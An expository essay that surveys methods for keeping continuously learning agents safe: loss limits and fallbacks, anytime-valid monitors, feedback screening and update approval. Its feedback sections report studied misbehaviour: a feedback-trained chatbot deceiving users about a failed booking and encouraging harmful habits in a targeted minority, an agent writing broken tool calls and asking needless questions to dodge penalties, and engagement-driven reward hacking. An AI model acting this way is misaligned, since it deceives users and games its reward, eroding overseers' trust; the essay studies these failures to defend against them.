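These methods assume that expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent knows the lowest average reward an untried action can give. If one trial could lose 1,000, the agent in the example would need about 20,000 baseline rounds to offset that loss. If losses were unbounded, no number of baseline rounds would be enough, and the agent would need another form of caution, such as the trusted region that Liaw and Plaut use.

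The budget also keeps growing while the agent behaves well. After a million baseline rounds it would be 50,000, and the requirement would then permit more than 111,000 consecutive rounds that earned nothing. A company that cannot survive a bad month needs a limit on each month's losses as well as on the total.

The baseline has to be a safe fallback. In a bandit problem, returning to it always rebuilds the budget, because each round starts afresh. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that returning to the baseline can fail to rebuild the budget when actions have lasting effects. For example, if an agent has let a machine overheat, the standard settings may perform badly until the machine cools down. Cheng (2026) points out in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* that an agent with no fallback it can certify as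 safe must stop when no action qualifies. Stopping is acceptable if the agent is choosing a landing page, but not if it is controlling a ventilator.

Most of these guarantees also concern expected rewards, so bad luck can still push the actual total below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) constrains the reward the agent actually receives, an approach it recommends for health care and investment.

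A company may also not know its baseline's exact reward. Suppose that reward is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent is considering an action identical to the baseline. A method that estimates the two separately compares the action's worst case with 90% of the baseline's best case, and gets 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14. By this estimate, the action might break the limit, although an exact copy of the baseline never could. Cheng avoids this by estimating the difference directly. Whatever the true reward is, the copy adds a tenth of it to the budget, which is at least 0.04.

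Cheng tested the idea in simulations with 20 past observations, 200 rounds of use and an α of 0.05. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the agent fell back on the baseline.

| Method | Past data on varied actions | Past data on the baseline only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 88.2 | 94.1 |
| Direct comparison | 19.4 | 91.8 |
| Direct comparison, with past rounds reassessed | 0.5 | 12.1 |

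An agent with separate estimates therefore hardly experimented. Direct comparison helped much less when the past data covered only the baseline, because years of records on one policy provide little information about the alternatives. Reassessing past rounds using new data removed most of the remaining caution. None of the agents with a limit broke the requirement, but an agent without one broke it in 16.4% of runs when it started with baseline data only. However, the simulated rewards followed a fixed rule that the agents knew was linear, and Cheng does not claim that the results hold when conditions change.

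### Alarms that people can check at any time

A shop may prefer to limit the agent's error rate and raise an alarm when the rate gets too high. If it runs a statistical test every day, the false alarms add up. When each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 days is over 99%. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies systems that use a language model to judge the work of another, measured false alarms on two datasets where nothing had changed. A commonly used rolling test raised them in 75% of runs on one and 67% on the other, while a test designed for continuous checking did so in about 3%.

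Such tests are called anytime-valid, and many of them work like a bet. Suppose the shop tolerates errors in 10% of refund decisions and an auditor checks each decision. The monitor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the agent is worse than the limit. It multiplies its money by 2.8 after a wrong decision and by 0.8 after a right one. If the agent errs exactly 10% of the time, the average multiplier is

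0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1,

so the bet is fair and the money does not grow on average. By a result from 1939 called Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs and however often people look at it. The shop can therefore set the alarm at $20 and accept a 5% chance of ever getting a false one.

If the agent errs 30% of the time from the start, the alarm typically sounds after about 20 decisions. At an error rate of 20%, it takes more than 100. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a more general result, in which a larger increase in error shortens the expected delay. This type of limit therefore takes longer to catch a gradual decline than a collapse.

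*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses the same kind of alarm for software agents and checks it after each search or tool call. When the alarm sounds, the agent can stop, pass the case to a person or search again before it gives a risky answer.

### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

The guarantee can still hold when the model changes. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that adjust themselves to new images without seeing the right labels. This can help when the images change, but it can also make a classifier give every image the same label. The paper's monitor tracks the average error of all the versions used so far, and raises an alarm when a cautious estimate of that average exceeds the original error by more than a tolerance, usually 5 percentage points.

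Without labels, the monitor has to infer errors from the classifier's uncertainty. This uncertainty only has to separate likely mistakes from likely successes, not give accurate probabilities. After a sudden, severe increase in image noise, the alarm sounded within 25 steps (batches of images) for all four adaptation methods. It did not sound when the images had not changed, or on satellite images where the error rose but remained within the limit. In a separate test, the researchers made a classifier collapse by setting its learning rate too high, and the monitor detected the collapse shortly afterwards.

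For methods that adjust only a classifier's last layer, uncertainty was unreliable, and the alarm failed under severe changes until the researchers replaced uncertainty with another measure. They also allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, and they acknowledge that detection may still be too slow where delays are very harmful.

Averaging an agent's error rate over its whole period of use can greatly delay the detection of a recent failure. Suppose an agent errs 10% of the time for 1,000 decisions, then 30% of the time, and the limit is 15%. The average does not pass 15% until about 333 decisions after the change. If the agent had made 10,000 decisions at the lower rate, it would take about 3,333. A monitor for an agent in long service therefore needs to give recent decisions more weight or restart the average from time to time.

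Human labels make the monitor more reliable but take people's time. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many from a second model. Suppose the second model reviews 1,000 refund decisions and marks 8% as wrong. Staff review another 100 and find 12% wrong, while the second model marks 9% of the same 100 as wrong. The second model seems to underestimate the error rate by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8 + 3 = 11%. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the second model is poor, but a poor model saves little human work.

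### When the alarm never stops

An alarm is useful only if the response to it is safe, but much of this research doesn't cover the response. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), for example, leaves safe model updates after an alarm to future work.

In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) studied a program that learned online to correct the forecasts of three fixed models, using five real datasets that included weather, electricity and traffic. An anytime-valid monitor watched for lasting changes and made the program learn faster when it detected one. The monitor's guarantee depended on its scores being exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. On artificial scores with this property, the alarm sounded in at most 1 of 60 runs. On the real data, it sounded in all 135 runs, although Han and Qu had added no errors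 to the data. The guarantee, had it held, would have limited alarms to about 7 of those runs.

Real measurements are rarely exchangeable. Today's weather, for example, resembles yesterday's. But the learning program also contributed to the problem, because as it adjusted itself, it changed the scores that the monitor used. When Han and Qu fed the whole system artificial data with no lasting changes, the alarm sounded in all 60 runs.

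During one disturbance in the weather data, the automatic response then made the error on one forecasting model 12 times as large as it was without the monitor. With the other two models, the corrections went out of control in all six runs, which never happened without the monitor. Most of the damage came from one part of the response, a partial reset of the program's estimate of its own uncertainty. A simpler safeguard, which limited how much a single odd observation could change the program, greatly reduced the harm from isolated errors and needed no statistical guarantee.

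This is a serious warning for anyone who attaches an automatic response to a monitored learner. It is weaker evidence against limits that trigger a fallback, because the response here made the program change faster, while a fallback would have stopped it from changing. A constant false alarm would instead keep the agent on its fallback permanently, which is also harmful. Han and Qu recommend testing the complete system on data where nothing is wrong and counting the alarms, which any team could do before relying on a limit.

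### Cooling data centres

Google's data centre cooling system is an early example of limits in industrial control. In 2016, Google began using an AI system that recommended cooling settings. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let a later version control the cooling directly. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), every five minutes this version read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose the action that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints.

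Several of the system's eight safety mechanisms were limits that people had set beforehand. The system discarded any action in which it had low confidence. It checked the remaining actions against the operators' constraints, and the data centre's local controller then checked the chosen action against its own. The second check was independent of the AI system, so it could still block a bad instruction if the first check failed. If the system broke a constraint anyway, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time and return to the ordinary rules.

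Google kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some savings, and planned to widen the range later. The improvement in energy efficiency still grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system gathered data. The system also found methods that surprised the operators, such as using winter weather to produce colder water than usual. Limits therefore need not prevent an agent from learning something new. Gamble and Gao do not report how often a constraint blocked an action or an operator took over, so their account is better evidence that a restricted agent can improve than that the restrictions prevented accidents.

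### Two health trials

Two clinical trials provide a fuller record of what went wrong. Oralytics, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024, had 79 participants at risk of dental disease. Twice a day for 70 days, a learning algorithm decided whether to send each participant a message encouraging them to brush their teeth. It learned from sensors in their toothbrushes and updated its policy every week. MiWaves, which ran from March to May 2024, used a similar algorithm with daily updates to help 122 people aged 18 to 25 reduce their cannabis use. Each person took part for 30 days.

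Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, explain how the teams sorted possible problems by severity:

- **Red:** a problem that could harm a participant's experience or ruin the scientific data, such as far too many messages. It needs immediate attention.
- **Yellow:** a problem that prevents the algorithm from learning or from tailoring its choices, such as missing sensor data. It also triggers an email, but staff have more time to fix it.
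- **Green:** a problem that staff must record so that they can allow for it when they analyse the results.

Fallbacks turned many red problems into yellow ones. If the Oralytics algorithm could not plan a participant's messages properly, it sent each one with probability 0.5. Every morning it also planned messages for the next 70 days, so a phone that received no new plan could use the last one. If data arrived damaged or late, the algorithm stored them but did not learn from them. In MiWaves, the central software sent messages with probability 0.5 when the algorithm was not working, and if an update failed, the previous policy stayed in place.

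The teams also limited the algorithm's choices. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes upper and lower thresholds for the number of messages and a permitted range for the probability of sending one. The range kept some randomness in the choices so that researchers could later work out whether the messages helped.

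The main problems during the trials were:

| Trial | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The algorithm's service was down on four days, affecting 23 or 24 people each day | Phones used the last saved plan |
| Oralytics | The algorithm could not read its database on three days, affecting one to five people each day | The algorithm sent messages with probability 0.5 |
| Oralytics | App data were missing on eight days, for one person each day | The algorithm did not learn from the affected data |
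| MiWaves | Data were missing or duplicated after people changed time zones | The algorithm did not learn from the affected data |
| MiWaves | The algorithm was not told that staff had removed fraudulent participants, so some people got decisions meant for others | Developers fixed the software within a day |
| MiWaves | The server ran short of memory twice, and the algorithm crashed | Developers added memory and a new alarm |

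In Oralytics, the fallbacks handled problems that would otherwise have required improvised changes to the algorithm. In MiWaves, fallbacks covered some failures, but the developers also had to change the algorithm during the trial so that it kept track of the right participants. All the problems in the table were ordinary software faults. Neither trial triggered the limits on the number of messages, so the trials provide no evidence on how well such limits would restrain an algorithm that had learned something harmful. The monitoring also missed some problems. In Oralytics, staff rather than the monitoring noticed that only a few participants had any messages scheduled, and a separate engineering fault made the data of 7 of the 79 participants unusable.

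The fallback was also unusually easy to choose, because tossing a coin to decide whether to send a toothbrushing reminder is harmless. Deciding whether to give a drug that way could be fatal, so a hospital would need a fallback such as the standard dose, and someone would have to check that it was safe for each patient.

### Harms that nobody thought of

The main objection to fixed limits is that people can set them only for harms they have imagined. In MiWaves, for example, the team added a memory alarm only after the server had failed twice. The alarm went off once more later in the trial, and the developers added memory again. Learning from failures this way is reasonable when a failure means a missed message, but it comes too late when the first failure is irreversible.

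Supporters can reply that a limit can work without specifying the cause of a harm. A cap on daily refunds works whether the agent overpays because of fraud, a software fault or something it learned wrongly. The error monitor of Schirmer and colleagues also detected both a change in the images and a collapse of the classifier. Limits on outcomes are therefore more robust than lists of forbidden actions. An organisation that can set only a few limits should start with the totals it cares about most, such as money lost or patients harmed.

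This reply works only for harms that affect the measured total. If the refund agent began refusing nearly every request from one town, its spending would fall and never reach the cap. An error monitor might also miss the problem if the town was small. Restricting the agent to familiar conditions, as Google did, gives some protection against harms nobody has listed or measured, but it also rules out improvements outside those conditions. A limit is most useful where people can measure the harm quickly, survive the amount they have agreed to tolerate, and switch to a fallback they know is safe.

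## The case for screening the feedback the agent learns from

A cap on refunds can stop the refund agent from overpaying, but the agent keeps learning from the complaints that taught it to overpay, so it will probably reach the cap again. Supporters of feedback screening argue that an online learner learns to do whatever its feedback rewards, and that correcting its actions one at a time doesn't fix the cause. They would rather have the supervisor spend time screening the feedback, because one bad batch can affect thousands of later decisions.

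The right remedy depends on what is wrong with the feedback. Noisy feedback contains honest mistakes in no particular direction, as when staff tick the wrong box. It slows learning, but over many cases the mistakes mostly cancel out. Malicious feedback comes from people who want the agent to learn something false, such as fraudsters who file invented complaints. Misdirected feedback is accurate but rewards the wrong thing, which is why the refund agent drifts towards paying everyone. Every upheld complaint is genuine, so a filter would find nothing to remove. The shop would have to add feedback instead, such as by auditing a random sample of approvals.

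### How much corruption a learner can survive

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies a learner whose feedback is mostly honest. Its main examples of dishonest feedback are click fraud and fake reviews. An adversary can change some rewards before the learner sees them. The total corruption, C, is the largest change to any option's reward in each round, added up over all rounds. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a C of 100 could mean 100 rounds with a completely reversed reward or 1,000 rounds with a reward that is off by 0.1.

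One standard algorithm tries every option in turn and drops an option once its results are clearly worse than another's. This works well with uncorrupted feedback, because the learner needs few trials to find the best option. But it relies on those few early results and never returns to an option it has dropped. Lykouris and colleagues show that corruption on the order of the logarithm of the number of rounds (about 14 for a million rounds) can make it drop the best option. If the next-best option earns 0.1 less per round, the learner then misses out on about 100,000 in reward over a million rounds. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) describes the same weakness in algorithms that favour the option with the highest plausible reward, the rule Wu and colleagues combined with a budget.

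Lykouris and colleagues run several learners at different speeds. The fastest settles on an option quickly but tolerates no corruption. The slower ones each receive a small random share of the rounds, and therefore only a small share of the corruption. When a slow learner rules out an option, the faster ones must drop it too. The method works without knowing the total corruption, C, in advance, and its regret grows in proportion to C. They also prove that any algorithm that does nearly as well as possible on honest feedback must have some growth of this kind.

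*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents a simpler method with a much better bound. The learner works in increasingly long periods. In each one, it favours the options that recently looked good but still gives the others a few trials, so a wrongly rejected option can recover. It judges options only on the previous period, so older corruption no longer affects its estimates directly. Corruption can shift an estimate by at most about twice the amount of corruption in the period divided by the number of rounds. A corruption of 100 could therefore shift it by 0.2 in a period of 1,000 rounds, but by only 0.003 in one of 64,000.

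Suppose there are five options, the best earns 0.1 more than each of the others, and C is 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first bound multiplies 5 × 100 by the sum of 1/0.1 over the four worse options, which is 40, and gives 20,000. Gupta and colleagues add 500 and 40 instead of multiplying them, and get 540. With the logarithms included, over a million rounds the first bound rises above 100,000, the most any learner could lose, and the second rises to about 4,500.

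According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), the additive form has become the standard benchmark, and researchers have extended it to problems where cases differ, as refund requests do. Some newer guarantees require stronger assumptions. For example, *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) assumes that the learner knows C in advance, but a shop facing fraudsters would not know it.

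These algorithms don't have to find the false feedback, because they limit its influence. This helps against malice, but only while the total corruption, C, is small compared with the number of rounds. If a misdirected signal is off by 0.1 in every round, C reaches 100,000 after a million rounds and the bounds no longer guarantee anything.

### Tay, and telling helpers from trolls

The best-known case of malicious users is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft apologised for its offensive posts two days later, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says that Tay began repeating what users wrote within hours, then produced offensive posts of its own. Microsoft had built filters and tested Tay on a small group of users. It blamed a coordinated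 attack that exploited a specific vulnerability, but The Next Web (2016) noted that it did not explain what the vulnerability was. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the behaviour Tay had learned and how much it was simply repeating, which makes the case weaker evidence about online learning than its fame suggests. It does show that a trial with a few users can fail to reveal what a hostile crowd will do.

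Meta's researchers faced the same problem when they opened their chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public in 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that they trained it in successive large batches rather than online, and calls for learning methods that hostile users cannot easily mislead. In a sample of users' messages, paid reviewers judged 31% to be poor quality, and 42% of those poor-quality messages to be rude or inappropriate.

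In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues tested whether software could separate helpful users from trolls. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using about 200 messages from simulated users who each supplied and labelled about ten. Half the data came from trolls. To screen the data, they trained models on part of it and compared the models' predictions with the labels in the rest. One screen removed each label that differed from the prediction, another removed everything from users whose labels differed too often, and a combined screen did both. The table gives the classifier's error rate on clean test data, in percent.

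| Screening | No trolls | Trolls who reverse 80% of labels | Careless labelling | Trolls who submit only subtle unsafe messages, marked "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 31 | 16 | 21 |
| By message | 5 | 19 | 8 | 31 |
| By user | 6 | 23 | 13 | 38 |
| By user and message | 5 | 12 | 8 | 28 |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The combined screen did best against ordinary trolls because people who mislabel one message tend to mislabel others, and ten labels are better evidence of how reliable a person is than one. A shop could look for fraudulent complaints the same way, by judging each customer's whole record.

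All three screens made the classifier worse against the trolls in the last column. The user screen discarded only messages from trolls and caught 63% of the trolls' messages, but the error still rose from 21% to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the difficulty was the lack of any correctly labelled messages of this subtle kind. Screening can remove wrong labels, but it doesn't add the missing correct ones.

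They also tried screening on 527 real messages from 81 conversations with BlenderBot 3. Taking a user's other messages into account again helped identify the bad ones, but the researchers did not test whether a chatbot learned better from the remaining messages, or whether errors would build up over repeated rounds of learning. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), human evaluators preferred a later version of the chatbot trained on the public's conversations to one that was not, although problems remained.

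### Honest ratings that teach the wrong lesson

Companies now also train language models on reactions from ordinary users, most of whom are not trying to mislead anyone. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot partly on the "Love" reactions that users can attach to a reply. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one, so the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would get one and used its predictions as a reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

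In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the strongest Love reward received 28% more Love reactions, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also began to say goodbye for no reason, in one case to a user who was typing gibberish. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, because people often leave a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. A weaker Love reward brought 9.7% more Love reactions and a 4% fall in helpfulness, without the repeated goodbyes.

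Users also rarely love a refusal, even a proper one, so the reward model learned to give refusals lower scores. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples with a safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They kept the data and relied on the separate safety score to counteract the penalty on refusals.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar trouble with Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so a model trained on these reactions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to rate conversations at the end, where flattery is common, a problem OpenAI had already met in ChatGPT. In the twelfth version, the reward model scored the new replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons while real engagement fell. Nie and colleagues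 stopped using the reactions as a direct training reward and kept them only to help select examples. They also decided to keep later versions below 65% in the reward model's comparisons, and so treat an unusually high score as a warning. Their target was still engagement, which is a doubtful measure of what is good for a user.

A small group of users can teach a model something harmful. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot for the kind of support a therapist might give, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. A supervisor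 who read 20 random conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of missing these users entirely. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change from the original model.

Williams and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the filters they tried was clearly best. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, the unfiltered model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With a filter, instead of lying, the model learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect. It learned this from borderline conversations that the filter let through. A more capable judge would probably catch more of them, and real users may behave differently from simulated ones. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a filter by how much obvious misconduct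 it removes.

### Cursor's live training loop

Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, has described a training loop that runs on real users' reactions several times a day. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward in simplified form. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

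0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026, Cursor applied the same idea to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

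1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The developers update the model's weights and run the new version on a set of tests.
4. If it has not become significantly worse, they release it and start again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Composer learns almost entirely from reactions to its latest version. In a live A/B test, which compares versions on different users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error.

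Composer also learned two bad habits from the loop. The first was writing broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which must be in the correct form. Cursor at first filtered out examples with invalid calls, so those examples never brought a penalty.

Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0 and so looks better. Penalties for failed attempts made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, which probably left more room for broken calls even if the loop never rewarded them. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. If they also score −1, the honest attempt is the better choice again.

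A filter is therefore unsafe if the agent can trigger it through its own behaviour. If the shop discarded every refund decision with an incomplete record, the agent could learn to leave records incomplete in difficult cases. The shop could instead discard feedback for reasons the agent does not control, such as a customer's history of fraud, or penalise incomplete records. But penalties work only when the screener can recognise the fault. An invalid tool call is easy to recognise, but Williams and colleagues found no clear advantage in penalising conversations their filter flagged as harmful.

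Composer's second habit was asking needless questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it could lose reward by making a bad edit but not by asking the user to clarify. It learned to ask instead of attempting risky edits, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour, though it does not say exactly what it changed.

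Composer's reward left out a penalty for asking, which the rules of Chow and of Dong and colleagues both include. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good earns −0.2 on average, so the agent asks instead. If the answer does not help, it has just as much reason to ask again. With a penalty of 0.3 for a needless question, it would attempt the edit, since −0.2 is better than −0.3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly advises developers to reward appropriate clarifying questions and penalise excessive ones.

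This complicates the case for agents that ask questions. A supervisor might mistake frequent questions for caution when the agent is only avoiding penalties. Meta's models had the opposite fault of asking too little. Both versions that Han and colleagues trained on Love reactions ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question as the original did. How often an agent asks can therefore depend more on the reward than on how unsure it is. One way to check is to measure how often the answers change what the agent does.

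Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes cheating easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done, so each attempt serves as a sort of bug report. This is plausible for code, which programmers run and inspect, but less so for the booking agent, whose users could not see that the tool had failed. And Cursor caught the needless questions by monitoring the rate of edits, because the reward did not reveal the problem.

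Better feedback can also mean more precise feedback. In a long session with hundreds of tool calls, one mistaken call hardly changes the final reward, so a single score for the whole session cannot show the model which step was wrong. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes targeting the mistaken step by adding a short written hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and training the model on how the hint would have changed its choice.

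### What screening costs

Every filter discards some good information. When Ju and colleagues applied their screens to data without trolls, the error rose from 4% to 5% or 6% because the screens removed honest labels. Removing noise may not even improve the model. Nie and colleagues had three people compare the replies in each pair. On a test of clear cases, a reward model trained only on pairs where all three agreed was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 71.0% for one trained on a single randomly chosen opinion per pair. Agreement did matter for testing, however, because the improvement from training showed up only on the clear cases.

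*Position* (2026) goes further, arguing that designs sacrifice performance indefinitely if they largely ignore feedback after deployment and leave people to decide when and how to update the agent. This argument is strongest where feedback is plentiful and mistakes are easy to correct, as with Tab's suggestions, and weaker where feedback from one group of users can teach the agent to harm that group.

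Screening also takes time, and feedback goes out of date quickly. One of Nie and colleagues' reward models, trained on data up to late September 2024, picked the reply people preferred in 73% of test pairs from its latest batch of data but only 57% from the October batch (guessing would get 50%). In a separate live test, training on prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older ones raised their measure of engagement depth by 10.6%. People cannot read billions of tokens within a five-hour cycle, so a company that wants feedback this recent has to leave most of the screening to software.

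That software may miss a great deal. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls it extremely difficult to design a perfect reward and filter out every run in which a model exploits it. The paper proposes a further defence after training, which looks for signs of such behaviour in the model's internal activity and reduces it while the model is in use. Even a perfect filter on rewards can miss bad habits that come from elsewhere. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the replies before scoring them, so that the reward model could not favour them. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations.

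The screener's own bias is harder to notice. If it removes feedback that conflicts with its predictions, it will tend to favor what its model has already learned. Suppose the shop starts selling a kettle with a new fault. The first complaints will look unlike earlier genuine ones, so a screener trained on the earlier complaints may reject the new ones as fraud, even though the agent needs to learn from them. Customers with unusual needs could also have their complaints rejected repeatedly. The shop can guard against this by keeping the rejected feedback and having staff check a random sample of it, just as random queries can uncover an agent's confident mistakes.

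## The case for approving each update before release

Filters on feedback screen for bad complaints and ratings, but an agent can also learn bad habits from feedback that looks harmless. Advocates of update approval therefore test what the agent has learned. They let it learn continuously, but people decide when each update takes effect. If a test reveals a bad habit, nobody has to work out which complaint caused it. If a released version performs badly, the company can return to the previous one, which is usually much easier than making an agent unlearn something.

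### From feedback to release

The refund shop could use this procedure:

1. The current version handles requests and stays as it is, while a copy learns from the feedback.
2. At a set time, the developers freeze the copy, which becomes the candidate.
3. They run the candidate on past requests for which staff have established the right answer, including known frauds.
4. If it does well, it decides 5% of new requests, chosen at random, and the shop compares its results with those of the current version.
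5. A person decides whether to expand the release or roll it back.

The limited release in the fourth step reduces harm mainly when problems take time to appear. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests a day and complaints take a week to arrive. A faulty version would decide 7,000 requests in that week if it handled all of them, but only 350 if it handled 5%. If staff could instead recognise a wrong decision at once, but needed 350 decisions to distinguish a faulty version from chance errors, the fault would affect the same number of requests under either release. Staff would detect it in about eight hours with a full release and in a week with a 5% release.

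Rolling back an update restores the earlier agent but does not undo the harm the update has already done to customers. When errors are irreversible, as with drug doses, people therefore have to rely much more on tests before release.

### How often to update

Frequent updates correct known mistakes sooner, but they also give bad versions more chances to get through. Suppose a new problem arises once a month and causes 20 wrong decisions a day until the next update fixes it. Each update also has a 1% chance of releasing a bad version, which makes 1,000 wrong decisions before the shop rolls it back. A new problem waits half an interval on average, so with T days between updates, the expected number of wrong decisions a year is

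12 × 20 × T/2 + (365/T) × 0.01 × 1,000.

| Days between updates | Waiting for fixes | Bad versions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 3,650 | 3,770 |
| 7 | 840 | 521 | 1,361 |
| 30 | 3,600 | 122 | 3,722 |

The best interval here is between five and six days. It would be shorter if bad versions were withdrawn sooner, for example because of an alarm after release. If a limited release cut the damage from 1,000 wrong decisions to 50, daily updates would bring the total down to about 300. But if that limited release lasted a week, every fix would arrive a week later, adding 1,680 wrong decisions a year.

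The calculation assumes that a bad version is equally likely however long the interval between versions. A candidate that has learned for a month may differ more from its predecessor than one that has learned for a day, but the shop also has more data to test it with.

### Testing a candidate on old records

Past records show only what happened after the old policy's choices, and the candidate would have chosen differently. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) explains how to use such records anyway. The user sets a minimum average reward and an acceptable chance of error. A candidate replaces the old policy only if a lower confidence bound on its average reward reaches the minimum. In the paper's experiments, the minimum was an estimate of the original policy's performance and the acceptable chance of error was 5%.

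Suppose the refund agent settles claims with either cash or a voucher, and scores 1 if the customer buys again and 0 if not. The old version chose between them with even odds. In 1,000 records, 350 of the 500 customers with vouchers bought again, as did 250 of the 500 with cash, so the old version's average reward was 0.60. The candidate would offer vouchers 80% of the time. Each voucher record therefore counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each cash record 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. The candidate's estimated average is

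(350 × 1.6 + 250 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.66.

The standard error, a measure of how far chance could shift this estimate, is about 0.022. The 95% lower bound is 0.66 − 1.645 × 0.022, or about 0.62, so the candidate passes. With the same proportions, the candidate needs about 380 records to pass. With 200, the bound would be 0.58 and the old version would stay.

Using the same records to choose a candidate and to test it would undermine the guarantee. Each additional candidate tested would add another chance of a wrong pass, just as each daily test adds another chance of a false alarm. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the records to choose one candidate and save the rest for a single test.

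Tests on Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving task, compared several ways of calculating the bound. The most cautious method produced an improvement from 900 recorded attempts, or 400 with an extra check against overfitting. A method that makes stronger assumptions needed as few as 50. Every version wrongly accepted a worse policy less than 0.6% of the time, well below the permitted 5%. There were no such errors in a grid puzzle or in an advertising task based on a large company's data, though the advertising results came from only ten runs.

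The permitted error, δ, applies to each update separately. The paper originally gave 2δ as the limit on the total chance of error over any number of updates, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ for k updates. With a δ of 5%, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 updates. A shop that updates daily and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a worse version during the year needs a δ of 0.05/365, or about 0.014%. In the voucher example, each update would then need about 1,840 records instead of 380. An agent updated every five hours, like Cursor's, would have about 1,750 updates a year, so it would need an even smaller δ for the same yearly risk.

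If developers only check that each candidate is not noticeably worse than its predecessor, they might miss a loss of half a percentage point each time, which would add up to 10 points over 20 updates. A minimum based on the original version's performance prevents this gradual decline, but it can still allow a candidate that is worse than its predecessor unless the developers raise the minimum as the agent improves.

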